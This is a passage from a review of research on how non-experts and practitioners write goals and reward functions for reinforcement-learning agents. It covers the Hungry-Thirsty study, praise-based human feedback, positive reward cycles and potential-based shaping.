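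Ayalew and colleagues also conclude that goals work better than steps or rules when a task has many possible situations, but the evidence for this is thin. To measure the effect of a feature, such as uncertainty about where a task will end, they compared a task that had the feature with one that didn't. In three of these comparisons, the task without the feature was the one with coffee or mail for the kitchen, on which the goals-only group did unusually badly. They also report that goals worked better than rules when a toy could start in any room, but their task-by-task analysis found no significant difference there.

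### Goals compared with numerical rewards

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed fifteen participants, most of whom had never taken an AI course, videos of an agent carrying out a task from start to finish. The agent was a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks or a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, participants wrote a goal and a numerical reward function that would produce the behaviour they had seen.

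Participants wrote a goal by choosing from six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". They wrote a reward function by filling in a grid with a score for each combination of a fact and an action. For example, the agent might get 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. The researchers then computed what an agent with those rewards would do and compared that behavior with the video.

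In Rani and colleagues' main study, 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the reward functions, although they had expected goals to be easier to get right. They then ran two smaller variants, one with videos that highlighted facts as they became false and one in which participants scored facts without having to pair them with actions.

| Version | Goals and rewards written | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
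|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 45 of each | 18% | 47% |
| Videos highlight facts that become false | 15 of each | 73% | 67% |
| Scores for facts alone | 15 of each | 67% | 67% |

Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts handle rewards about as well as goals, though participants preferred goals. In the main study, participants took an average of 82 seconds to specify a goal and 149 seconds to specify a reward function, and 13 of the 15 found goals easier.

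A separate group of 15 people did the reverse task, choosing which of three videos matched a given goal or reward function. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. So people could usually recognise the result of a correct specification, even though most of the goals in the main study were wrong.

The samples are too small to show that the two formats are equally easy. Only five people took part in the first variant, and each wrote three goals and three reward functions. Rani and colleagues infer from the second variant that scoring actions had helped people write rewards. But 67% of the rewards were correct when people couldn't score actions, compared with 47% when they could. These percentages are hard to compare because the second variant used only the suitcase task.

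### Writing too much and writing too little

Rani and colleagues define a specification as correct if the behaviour in the video is optimal under it. A correct specification is *underspecified* if other behaviour would be equally good under it. It is *overspecified* if only the intended behaviour is optimal but a smaller specification would be enough. The size of a goal is the number of facts in it, and the size of a reward function is the number of nonzero scores.

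Under this definition, a grid full of zeros correctly specifies any behaviour, because every policy then earns the same. Rani and colleagues use this example in a proof. The definition slightly favours rewards, since 4 of the 45 reward functions counted as correct even though they also allowed other behaviour, while any goal that left out a necessary fact counted as wrong. Without those four, 38% of the rewards were correct, still about twice the figure for goals.

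The researchers expected people to write too little, but most wrote too much. Of the 45 reward functions, 16 were correct but overspecified, and only one was correct and as small as possible. For goals, the numbers were six and two. About three quarters of the incorrect goals contained facts that did not belong there. (Rani and colleagues say that 0.027% left facts out, but there were only 37 incorrect goals, so they presumably mean one goal, or 2.7%.)

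The most common mistake in the goals was including facts that were true only partway through the task. Someone who saw the robot pick up a suitcase, carry it across the room and put it down might list both "holding the suitcase" and "the suitcase is at its destination". If the robot must put the suitcase down to deliver it, no final state contains both facts, so the goal is impossible. Ayalew and colleagues found the same mistake of stating steps in place of outcomes.

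The same habit does much less harm in Rani and colleagues' reward grid. A few points for moving while holding the suitcase can add to the points for finishing with it in the right place, and the agents in the study could not get stuck in loops. In other tasks, an agent may be able to keep collecting the points for an intermediate step, as the robot does when it stays in the kitchen with the toy. The finding that people handle rewards as well as goals is therefore limited to tasks where this mistake does little harm.

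### Why 60% in one study and 18% in the other?

The two studies seem to disagree about how well people can state goals, but they define goals differently. Rani and colleagues require every listed fact to be true at the end, so a single fact from the middle of the task can ruin the goal. Ayalew and colleagues let users enter several separate goals, and an unnecessary one did damage only if it earned too many points. Their goals are closer to what Rani and colleagues call a reward, and the success rates for those two are not far apart, at 60% and 47%.

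The instructions differed too. Ayalew and colleagues described the desired result in words and gave participants a long tutorial, a quiz and the chance to test their programs. Rani and colleagues showed participants short demonstrations, then asked them to work out the goal from a video of the whole process. The demonstrations labelled a goal as "facts to be achieved", and a robot that has picked up a suitcase has, in the ordinary sense, achieved holding it. The jump from 18% to 73% when the videos highlighted facts that became false suggests many people had lost track of the final state or misunderstood the label. The size of the jump is very uncertain because the second group had only five people.

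A third study had a result between the two. Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2024), in *Goal-Oriented End-User Programming of Robots*, gave 32 people ten minutes to write goals for a robot helping to clean up after a dinner. Fourteen produced plans that were correct or nearly correct. Some interviewees said that goals were hard to reason about and required a shift in thinking away from actions. These remarks suggest more directly than the error counts do that a habit of thinking in steps causes some of the trouble.

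People can describe a process without being shown one. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, told 30 people to have a hospital robot achieve two outcomes in no particular order. The patient should have ibuprofen, and the doctor should have an X-ray file. When participants first described the task in their own words, 77% used ordering words such as "then" or "next". Some had a reason. One participant thought a patient's medicine should come before a doctor's files, so an order that looks like a mistake may be a real preference.

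Another participant gave a reason for detailed instructions that is almost the opposite of the human-interpreter assumption. This participant said that people often mess up when instructions are not specific, and that a robot would probably do worse. So someone who trusts the machine too little can write the same list of steps as someone who gives instructions out of habit. Explaining how the robot plans might reassure the first person but would not necessarily change what the second one writes.

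Li and Porfirio also measured the effect of the extra detail. They asked participants to turn their descriptions into a sequence of actions. The 21 sequences that achieved both outcomes had an average of 9.5 actions, which software cut to 4.5 by removing whatever the robot could work out for itself. The researchers then moved objects around the simulated hospital. The number of steps the robot needed rose from 22.3 to 25.1 for the original sequences but fell from 20.0 to 19.6 for the trimmed ones. Someone who tells the robot to go to the pharmacy for the ibuprofen is assuming that the ibuprofen is there. So people can give more detail than the robot needs for the situation they have in mind and still fail to allow for a change in that situation.

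This also explains why omissions were common in Ayalew and colleagues' study and rare in Rani and colleagues'. Participants who programmed the household robot often had to imagine where a toy or a person might be, whereas those who watched the videos had already seen the only situation their goals and rewards had to cover.

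## What goes wrong when trained practitioners write a reward function?

Most of the people who wrote goals and rewards in the studies so far had no background in reinforcement learning, so inexperience could explain their mistakes. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people who did have that background a small task, an exact measure of success and an hour to work. Sixteen submitted a reward function whose optimal policy fails in at least some versions of the task.

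### An agent that must drink before it can eat

The task, Hungry-Thirsty, comes from *Where Do Rewards Come From?* by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), who had a computer search thousands of reward functions for the best one. In Booth and colleagues' version, an agent spends 200 steps in a small grid with a few internal walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners vary between agents. On each step the agent can move one square, eat or drink.

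Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent is not thirsty. Eating removes hunger for one step. Drinking removes thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning on each later step.

The measure of success is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not add to this number, but an agent that never drinks soon becomes unable to eat. The best policy is to drink, walk to the food, eat until thirsty again, and walk back to the water.

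A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows the true measure in this form and the rewards that participants P25 and P23 submitted.

| State of the agent | True measure | P25 | P23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry only | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty only | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

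A participant could have entered the true measure itself, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and had a valid reward function in under a minute.

### Thirty people with an hour each

The participants came from four American research universities. To qualify, they needed to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in their research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five research master's students and one a postdoctoral researcher. They knew the definition of return, but few can have spent many years designing rewards.

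Each participant used a programming notebook to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and then train agents. They thought aloud while an experimenter took notes. The notebook plotted how often the agent avoided hunger, its return under the participant's own reward function, and where in the grid it spent its time. Participants could also watch a trained agent move. It was therefore fairly easy to spot an agent that earned a high return but hardly ever ate.

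Participants had to train at least three agents and submit their best configuration after 55 minutes. They received $40, plus $10 if an agent trained with their configuration finished in the top ten. The written instructions warned that an agent could not simply "hang out" at the food, because it would become thirsty, but gave no such warning about the water.

### Valid with food nearby, invalid with food far away

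Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward function without using a learning algorithm. They used value iteration, a standard method, to compute the optimal policy under the participant's reward and discount rate, then ran that policy for 100 test episodes. The reward function was *valid* for that placement of food and water if the policy avoided hunger as well as the optimal policy for the true measure did. A reward function is *invalid* if its optimal policy does not behave as the designer intended.

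The first 12 participants had a 6×6 grid. They struggled, so the other 18 had a 4×4 grid.

| Grid | Participants | Valid with food and water closest | Valid with food and water farthest apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4×4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

The walk between food and water takes 3 to 9 steps in the smaller grid and 5 to 16 in the larger one.

Because the sample was only 30 people, the true rate of invalid rewards among similar practitioners could be from about 36% to 70%. Even 36% is high for a task with four numbers and a known answer.

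At least 11 participants wrote a reward that was valid when food and water were closest together and invalid when they were farthest apart. Some of them may never have seen their reward fail. The notebook chose new corners for food and water each time a participant trained a new agent, and only 4 of the 12 possible placements put them in opposite corners. If all 12 were equally likely, someone who trained only three agents had about a 30% chance of never getting one of those four.

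### Scoring states

P25 explained the four numbers while choosing them. Being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, so it got the maximum of 1, and being both was worst, so it got −1. P25 thought avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger and chose the two middle numbers accordingly.

*Scoring states* means giving each state a number for how good it is without working out how the numbers add up over time. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants reasoned this way at some point. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state.

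P25's scores make some sense as judgments of how good each state is, although the true measure gives the maximum score for being thirsty but not hungry. As a reward function, they make it optimal for the agent to stand at the water and drink until the run ends. A simplified calculation, not from the study, shows why. It assumes that the food is nine steps from the water and that the agent never becomes thirsty on the way to the food. Once the agent starts eating, it becomes thirsty on the tenth meal on average.

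| Part of the round trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink, then walk to the food | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Eat without becoming thirsty | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Eat and become thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9 |
| Whole trip | 29 | 0.09 on average | 2.65 |

If the agent gets one more meal before it becomes thirsty, the average is 0.12. An agent that keeps drinking at the water earns up to 0.3 per step, or nearly 0.2 if thirst can return between drinks. The agent loses as much reward on the walk back as it gains from nine good meals, so it does better by never leaving the water.

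The calculation ignores discounting, the 200-step limit and the chance of becoming thirsty on the way to the food. The last omission makes the round trip look better than it is, because the agent completes a nine-step walk without becoming thirsty only 39% of the time. If the agent turns back for a drink whenever it becomes thirsty on the way, the averages per step are as follows.

| Reward function | Stay at the water | Round trip, food 3 steps away | Round trip, food 9 steps away |
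|---|---|---|---|
| True measure | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| P25 | up to 0.3 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| P23 | up to 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

Under the true measure, fetching food is always better than staying at the water. Under P25's and P23's rewards, fetching food is worthwhile when it is three steps away but not when it is nine. The four numbers don't include the distance, so someone who thinks only about how good each state is has no reason to consider it.

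Ranking the states more carefully would not have been enough to fix P25's reward function, because the same ranking can lead to either policy, depending on the sizes of the numbers. Suppose the four rewards were −1, −0.45, −0.5 and 1, in the order of the earlier table. These rank the states exactly as P25 did, but the agent now gets −0.45 per step for staying at the water and an average of −0.37 per step for the nine-step round trip, so it should go and eat.

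### People who saw the problem and people who did not

P23 told the experimenter that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water and not look for food. P23 also saw that a penalty for being hungry and thirsty would make this worse. Yet P23 submitted a reward function that gives 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and Booth and colleagues found that it fails in this way when food and water are in opposite corners. So a designer can understand how an agent accumulates reward and still get the numbers wrong, because they don't know how large a reward is safe.

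Others chose numbers more loosely. P28 gave the best state 1 and the worst −1, settled on −0.25 for one of the middle states, and said of the other, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value." Some relied on folklore. P25, for instance, had "heard that reward scaling is pretty important". But half of the participants pointed to a specific fault before at least one change to their reward. P5, for example, realised that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty would also apply on the way back to the water.

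Booth and colleagues conclude that participants wrote invalid rewards mainly because they neglected accumulation. This is plausible, but it rests on an analysis of what participants said, not on an experiment that removed the supposed cause. The paper also does not report how many of the people who scored states wrote invalid rewards. Since 25 people scored states and only 16 rewards were invalid, at least 9 of those people submitted a valid reward. At least four people must have both scored states and mentioned accumulation. Scoring states is therefore risky but sometimes works, especially if the designer then watches the agent and corrects the numbers.

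The format probably also encouraged participants to rank the states. They had to enter one number in a box beside the name of each of four states, and could not reward an event, such as taking a drink when thirsty, or progress towards the food. Someone writing a reward function in Python might start with the measure of success instead, so the 83% may not apply to ordinary practice.

### Help that the agent did not need

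All but one of the participants (97%) used *shaping*, which means adding rewards to help an agent learn, on top of the rewards that measure success. In Hungry-Thirsty, a designer might reward the agent for not being thirsty, so that it discovers the value of water sooner.

The agent did not need this help, because every algorithm in the notebook could learn from the true measure alone. Booth and colleagues later compared 107 of the reward functions participants had tried, and the true measure was the best for two of the four algorithms they tested.

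The participants still had reasons to shape the reward. The $10 bonus depended on total performance across training, so an agent that learned sooner scored higher. Earlier results also favoured shaping in this task. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions with one learning algorithm and found that the simplest kind of reward, a positive number for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly even at its best. The best function overall gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for hungry only, 1 for thirsty only and 0.5 for neither.

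In that function, the penalty for becoming thirsty while hungry is just 0.04. Performance peaked at this value, and only a narrow range of thirst penalties did better than having none. P25's penalty was 1.3. Singh and colleagues described P25's fault fourteen years before Booth and colleagues published their study. Some of Singh's reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life but rewarded being free of thirst so highly that the agent did not eat often enough.

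The high rate of shaping fits the prediction that designers will write steps in place of outcomes, since drinking is only a step towards eating. But the test is weak, because most designers who shape do so deliberately. In Booth and colleagues' separate survey of practitioners, 15 of 24 said they had shaped their latest reward function. Sutton and Barto's textbook also contains an example of shaping. They advise designers to use rewards to specify what an agent should achieve and not how, but Booth and colleagues point out that one of the textbook's agents gets a bonus for exploring.

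There is a way to score states safely. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox, one of Booth's co-authors, recommends writing a reward function without shaping first and keeping any shaping in a separate function. The slides list several methods that leave the optimal policy unchanged under certain assumptions. In the best-known one, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, the designer gives each state *s* a score Φ(*s*), and the agent receives an extra reward for the change in score when it moves to a new state *s′*:

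extra reward = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

With P25's scores and a discount rate of 0.99, an agent that stays at the water without becoming thirsty gets an extra reward of 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.3, or −0.003, per step. It can no longer collect reward by standing still, because it gains reward when it enters a good state and loses it when it leaves. If the designer adds this extra reward to the true measure, the agent gets hints about which states are promising, and fetching food is still the best policy. P25's scores could have been useful in this formula, but they were harmful when used directly as rewards.

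### Rewards that suit one algorithm

A reward function can be valid and still fail, because an agent may not learn the optimal policy in the time available. Participant P20 tried reward values of −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, then submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100. Booth and colleagues trained agents on both sets with DDQN, a learning algorithm that uses neural networks. Over 5,000 training episodes of 200 steps, agents with the first set avoided hunger on 138,092 steps, or about 28 per episode. Agents with the submitted set avoided it on 1,031 steps, or about one every five episodes.

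Booth and colleagues call a reward function *overfitted* if it does well in the conditions in which the designer tested it but worse than an alternative across a wider range. They define a *learning context* as an algorithm, its settings and an environment. Let *P*(*r*, *D*) be the average true performance of agents trained with reward *r* in a set of contexts *D*. Suppose the designer tested in a narrow set *D*₁ drawn from a wider set *D*. Then a reward function *r*₁ is overfitted to *D*₁ if there is another reward function *r*₂ for which

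*P*(*r*₁, *D*₁) > *P*(*r*₂, *D*₁), but *P*(*r*₁, *D*) < *P*(*r*₂, *D*).

They used a simpler test for the participants. They trained agents on every reward each person had tried, an average of 4.1 per person, using three algorithms at standard settings. A participant counted as having overfitted if, with any of the three algorithms, an earlier reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 steps without hunger over the 5,000 episodes. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least for the nearest placement, 15 (68%) met this criterion.

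The threshold is a matter of choice and amounts to only four steps per episode. The test also counts a submitted reward as overfitted if it does worse under any one of three algorithms. When the researchers instead compared performance averaged over all three, 11 of 24 people (46%) had overfitted. Neither version checks whether the submitted reward did better in the participant's own setting, which is the first half of the formal definition, so some of the 15 may simply have picked the wrong one of their attempts.

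Overfitting was not necessarily a mistake in this task. Participants' bonuses depended on an agent trained with their own choice of algorithm and settings, so they had no incentive to find a reward function that worked with other algorithms or settings. Overfitting becomes a problem when researchers reuse a reward function to compare algorithms, because the algorithm it was tuned for has an unfair advantage.

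Booth and colleagues also measured how much the choice of context matters in general. They generated 5,196 reward functions and left out those that obviously favoured staying at the water. They trained ten agents on each with the Q-learning algorithm, ranked the rewards by true performance, and repeated this with different settings. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of rewards, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

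| What changed | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount rate, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount rate, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm (six pairs) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.12 means that two rankings agree on 56% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Knowing that one reward beat another at one setting is therefore almost no help in predicting which will do better at a different setting.

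This may overstate the problem for a sensible designer. Many of the 5,196 functions are probably poor, and when agents learn almost nothing from several functions, the ranking of those functions is largely noise. Changing the discount rate also changes what the agent should do. At a discount rate of 0.5, a meal nine steps away is worth about 0.2% of an immediate one, so an agent has little reason to fetch it.

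The most dramatic differences also shrink when the experiments are repeated. One participant's reward function produced an average of 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN and only 107 with another algorithm, A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference is still large, but the researchers had picked the most extreme case, and such results are usually less extreme when repeated.

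### Beyond one gridworld

All of these results come from a single toy problem, which Booth and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. A later study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), used a modified version of the same gridworld with 11 practitioners, so it does not widen the range of tasks.

There is some evidence of the same fault in more serious work. Knox describes a check on nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. The check compares a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. In a simplified example from the slides, a car earns 1 point for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 when it crashes, for a total of 3, while the parked car gets 0. Each number looks reasonable by itself, and the fault appears only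 in the sum. The published rewards do not show how their designers reasoned, so we cannot confirm from them that scoring states was the cause.

More of the usual instruction might not help much. According to *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably has a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and the rest covers how to maximise it. Students may therefore learn to calculate a return from given rewards without ever practising how to choose rewards that give the right behaviour the highest return.

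### Is scoring states a programming mistake?

None of the four predictions from programming research included scoring states, and the study tests those predictions only in part. Participants could not leave out a state, because the notebook required a number for each one. The 11 or more rewards that failed only when food was far away look like missing cases, and that count is well above the one or two in 30 that would have counted against that prediction. But some of these designers may have considered distant food and misjudged the sums. Booth and colleagues do not report anyone saying that the agent would understand what they meant, so the study offers no support for the human-interpreter assumption.

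Scoring states does resemble some novice errors about how a computer runs a program. Ignoring discounting, the agent's return comes from a loop like this:

```
total = 0
for step in range(200):
    state = next_state(state, policy)
    total = total + reward(state)
```

The designer writes only the `reward` function and does not see the loop in the learning software that calls it 200 times. Someone who reads `reward(state)` as a judgment of a state has misunderstood how the software will use the number, much as some students misunderstand when a computer checks the condition of a `while` loop.

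The closest counterpart among novice errors is confusing events with states in trigger-action rules. P25 gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, as one might give a mark for remembering to drink. Such a mark is given once, for an event, but the agent receives the reward on every step while the state lasts, just as a state trigger keeps switching the heating off while the window is open. The robot that stays in the kitchen with the toy exploits the same property, although its user arrived at the reward by listing steps rather than ranking states.

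The word "reward" may add to the confusion, and Knox asks whether it is harming reward design. An everyday reward usually comes once, after an achievement. Several of the terms Knox lists from other fields, such as "fitness", "utility" and "score", correspond to the return and have no counterpart for the reward on a single step. People who are used to judging whole outcomes may do the same with a number that the agent collects 200 times. Non-experts who give an agent live feedback also tend to ignore how it accumulates.

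Scoring states differs from a typical novice misconception because the participants had met the definition of return in courses or research, so many of them probably knew the rule and did not apply it. This is more like the skipped steps in Allwood's study of mathematical problem-solving, which students never noticed, than like a false belief about Python. A researcher could test this by asking designers to estimate, before they submit, the return from staying at the water and from fetching food. Those who had only skipped the calculation should then correct their rewards, while those with a false belief about how rewards work should get the estimates wrong.

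The other difference is that a learning agent searches for the best policy. In an ordinary program, forgetting that a line runs 200 times only produces a wrong total. A learning agent will find the one state where a small, careless bonus repeats indefinitely, unless it cannot get stuck there, as in the tasks that Rani and colleagues used. Programming research can explain why a designer forgets the loop, but it has no figures for how often programmers make this mistake. It also gives little idea of how much harm the mistake does once an agent starts searching.

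## Do people use reward as praise and blame?

A person can reward an agent by hand instead of writing a reward function in advance. They watch what the agent does and press a key for good or bad. The learning software usually treats each press as a number to add to a running total, but the person may mean it as praise or blame for what the agent just did, much as "good dog" normally tells a dog that it has just done the right thing.

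### Praise for an empty bowl

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could turn, pick things up, put them down and use them. Participants could send the robot a number between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse, and could attach it to a particular object, such as the spoon. The instructions described these numbers as feedback. The algorithm treated every one as a reward for the whole situation, with a discount rate of 0.75.

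Many participants used the messages to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the baking tray while it was empty on the shelf in front of her. There was nothing to praise about an empty object on a shelf, so Thomaz and colleagues interpret this as a hint to pick it up. For eight people, fewer than half of the object messages were about the last object Sophie had used. A standard algorithm credits a reward to what has already happened, so it cannot interpret such a hint.

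Participants also praised more than they criticised, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Most already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that others may have stopped criticising because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

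All but one participant eventually taught Sophie the task, and they adjusted to her as they went. Many tried the object messages, noticed that these had no special effect, and stopped using them.

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found the same surplus of praise in two of their earlier experiments, in which people trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Of 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear even ten lines in a game, but their trainers gave them more praise than blame.

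### A dog that never goes indoors

Too much praise does no harm if the agent treats it as a comment on its last action, but it can do a lot of harm if the agent adds it up and the task has an end. The agent then stops receiving praise when it finishes the task.

Suppose an owner wants a dog to walk along a path and into the house. The owner gives 1 point for each step towards the house, including the last one through the door, and −0.5 for each step away. Training ends when the dog goes in. When the dog is one step from the door, it can go in and earn 1 point, or it can step back and then forward again, for −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 points, and repeat this for as long as it likes. At a discount rate of γ, pacing back and forth forever has a return of

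(−0.5 + γ) / (1 − γ²)

| Discount rate | Return from going in | Return from pacing forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | no limit |

This is a *positive cycle*, a loop that brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain. The dog goes in if the discount rate is below about 0.82 and paces if it is higher. At Sophie's rate of 0.75, the dog would go in, which may be one reason so much praise did not stop her from finishing the cake.

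The owner could make the last step worth more, but at a discount rate of 0.99 it would have to be worth about 25 times as much as any other step. It is easier to stop praising the intermediate steps, or to scold the dog for each step back as strongly as they praise it for each step forward.

Knox and Stone tested the effect of the discount rate by having people recruited online teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares. They randomly assigned each trainer an agent with one of the five discount rates in the table. Agents with a rate of 0, which maximize only the next reward, reached the water all five times significantly more often than agents with a rate of 0.9 or 1. Knox and Stone then looked for positive cycles in the rewards that the agents had learned to predict, and found at least one for 35 of the 42 trainers (83%). Even among the trainers who gave more blame than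 praise, half had created a positive cycle.

In a separate analysis, Knox and Stone gave the reward patterns of 19 people who had trained the hill-climbing car to new agents with different discount rates. At a rate of 1, all 19 agents performed as badly as the task allowed, yet they collected more predicted reward per attempt than agents with a rate of 0. The original trainers had been responding to an agent with a rate of 0, so they never had a chance to correct the circling.

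These results help explain why researchers who used live human feedback nearly always chose discount rates below 0.9, a pattern that Knox and Stone found and the researchers themselves had not remarked on. Programmers rarely use rates that low with a reward function written in code.

### Thirty-six of thirty-nine teachers

Whether people create positive cycles is a useful test of what they mean by a reward. Someone who expects the learner to accumulate reward should avoid creating them, but someone who is only marking actions as right or wrong has no reason to. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes a series of experiments based on this difference.

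Participants saw a garden of nine tiles, with a path along two sides and a house at the end. They had to teach virtual dogs to follow the path to the house without stepping on the other four tiles. In the first experiment, each participant watched 24 dogs make one move each, covering every possible move. They responded to each dog on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

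Of 39 participants, 36 created at least one positive cycle. Ho and colleagues had also asked participants what a dog would think of various combinations of reward and punishment, to avoid assuming that a treat exactly cancels a shock. For instance, 25 of the 39 said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by two praises than nothing. The researchers used these answers to judge cycles that mixed reward and punishment. By their own account, then, many people set up cycles that a dog would enjoy. One such cycle went three steps along the path and then back to the start through the garden, and earned a dog 1.20 points on average.

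Participants meant different things by their rewards. Fifteen mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 responded to the type of tile, rewarding a dog for stepping onto the path even if it was walking away from the house. These 16 were scoring states, much like the practitioners in Hungry-Thirsty, though all but five had mentioned the house when asked what the dog should learn.

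Ho and colleagues checked whether the labels on the scale had caused the result. For 40 new participants, the labels described only physical consequences, from a shock to a biscuit. For another 40, they described only words, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. Almost the same number of people created positive cycles in each group, 36 in the first and 35 in the second.

People reduced their praise slowly once a dog had mastered the task. In one experiment with 41 participants, the dog performed perfectly for seven consecutive simulated days. By then the long loop through the garden no longer gave a clearly positive net reward, but participants were still rewarding the intermediate steps.

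### The same praise, two kinds of learner

In the last three experiments, with 180 people each, the learners responded to feedback. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised reward in the usual way. The other two treated feedback as evidence about what the teacher wanted. They started with a set of policies that the teacher might have in mind and updated the probability of each with Bayes' rule:

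P(policy | feedback so far) ∝ P(feedback so far | policy) × P(policy)

Suppose a learner thinks a teacher praises 90% of correct moves and 10% of incorrect ones, and that a certain move is equally likely to be correct or incorrect. After the teacher praises the move once, the learner is 90% sure that it is correct, and after a second time, almost 99% sure. More praise makes the learner more confident about the move but gives it no reason to go back and repeat the move.

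Participants taught all six learners to stay on the path. Those whose learners treated feedback as evidence were much more successful at getting them into the house, while many of the reward-maximising learners walked back and forth collecting praise. In general, the better an algorithm was at maximising reward, the harder it was to teach. The results were similar when participants had to guide a four-year-old boy to the bathroom without letting him track mud onto a white carpet.

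Ho and colleagues simulated a teacher who successfully taught all six reward-maximising learners. This teacher gave a large reward for entering the house, punished wrong moves, and gave no praise along the way. The human participants had ten simulated days to discover a similar method. On average, they reduced their praise for intermediate steps no more when the learner was exploiting it than when it was not.

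### Rewards that cancel around a loop

A designer who wants to encourage intermediate steps without creating a positive cycle can use *potential-based shaping*, the method that would have made P25's scores for hunger and thirst harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out its theory. Each move from *s* to *s′* earns an extra γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where the score Φ of a state is called its *potential*. Over a run of *n* steps from *s*₀ to *s*ₙ, the discounted extra rewards add up to

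[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the run is a loop, *s*ₙ is the same state as *s*₀, and the total is −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(*s*₀). This is zero without discounting and a small loss with discounting if the potential is positive. Wiewiora (2003) compares the potential to the height of a landscape. A walker who returns to the starting point has climbed and descended the same distance.

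In the dog example, let the four squares of the path have potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let the potential be 0 once the dog is indoors and training is over. The only real reward is 1 point for going in. With a discount rate of 0.9, the dog at the door gets 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2 for stepping back and 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 for stepping forward again. If it repeats this forever, its return is −3. If it goes in, its return is −2, which is 0.9 × 0 − 3 for the change in potential plus 1 for arriving. Going in is better by 1 point, the same margin as without shaping.

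Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward may change which policy is optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lacked this form. In one case from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting its bonus repeatedly.

Human feedback doesn't have this form either. If it did, then without discounting, a teacher would scold a dog for each step back exactly as strongly as they had praised it for the step forward. But in Ho and colleagues' experiment with the two sets of labels, 55 of the 80 participants rewarded a dog for moving in both directions between the same two squares of the path.

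### Do people misunderstand the machine?

Like novice programmers, these teachers may have made the human-interpreter assumption, using a signal with an exact meaning as if a person were receiving it. If so, the remedy would be to explain to people how the learner works.

Non-experts seem to have little idea that an agent tries to maximise its long-term reward. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 124 people with no training in AI an agent playing a simple strategy game, with the score on display, and asked them to describe how it made decisions. Only 46 wrote that it aimed to maximise its long-term score, and 13 mentioned that it took the future into account. Most of the 46 had seen charts of the agent's predicted score for each option. However, participants described the agent in their own words, so someone who left out the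 score may still have known that it mattered.

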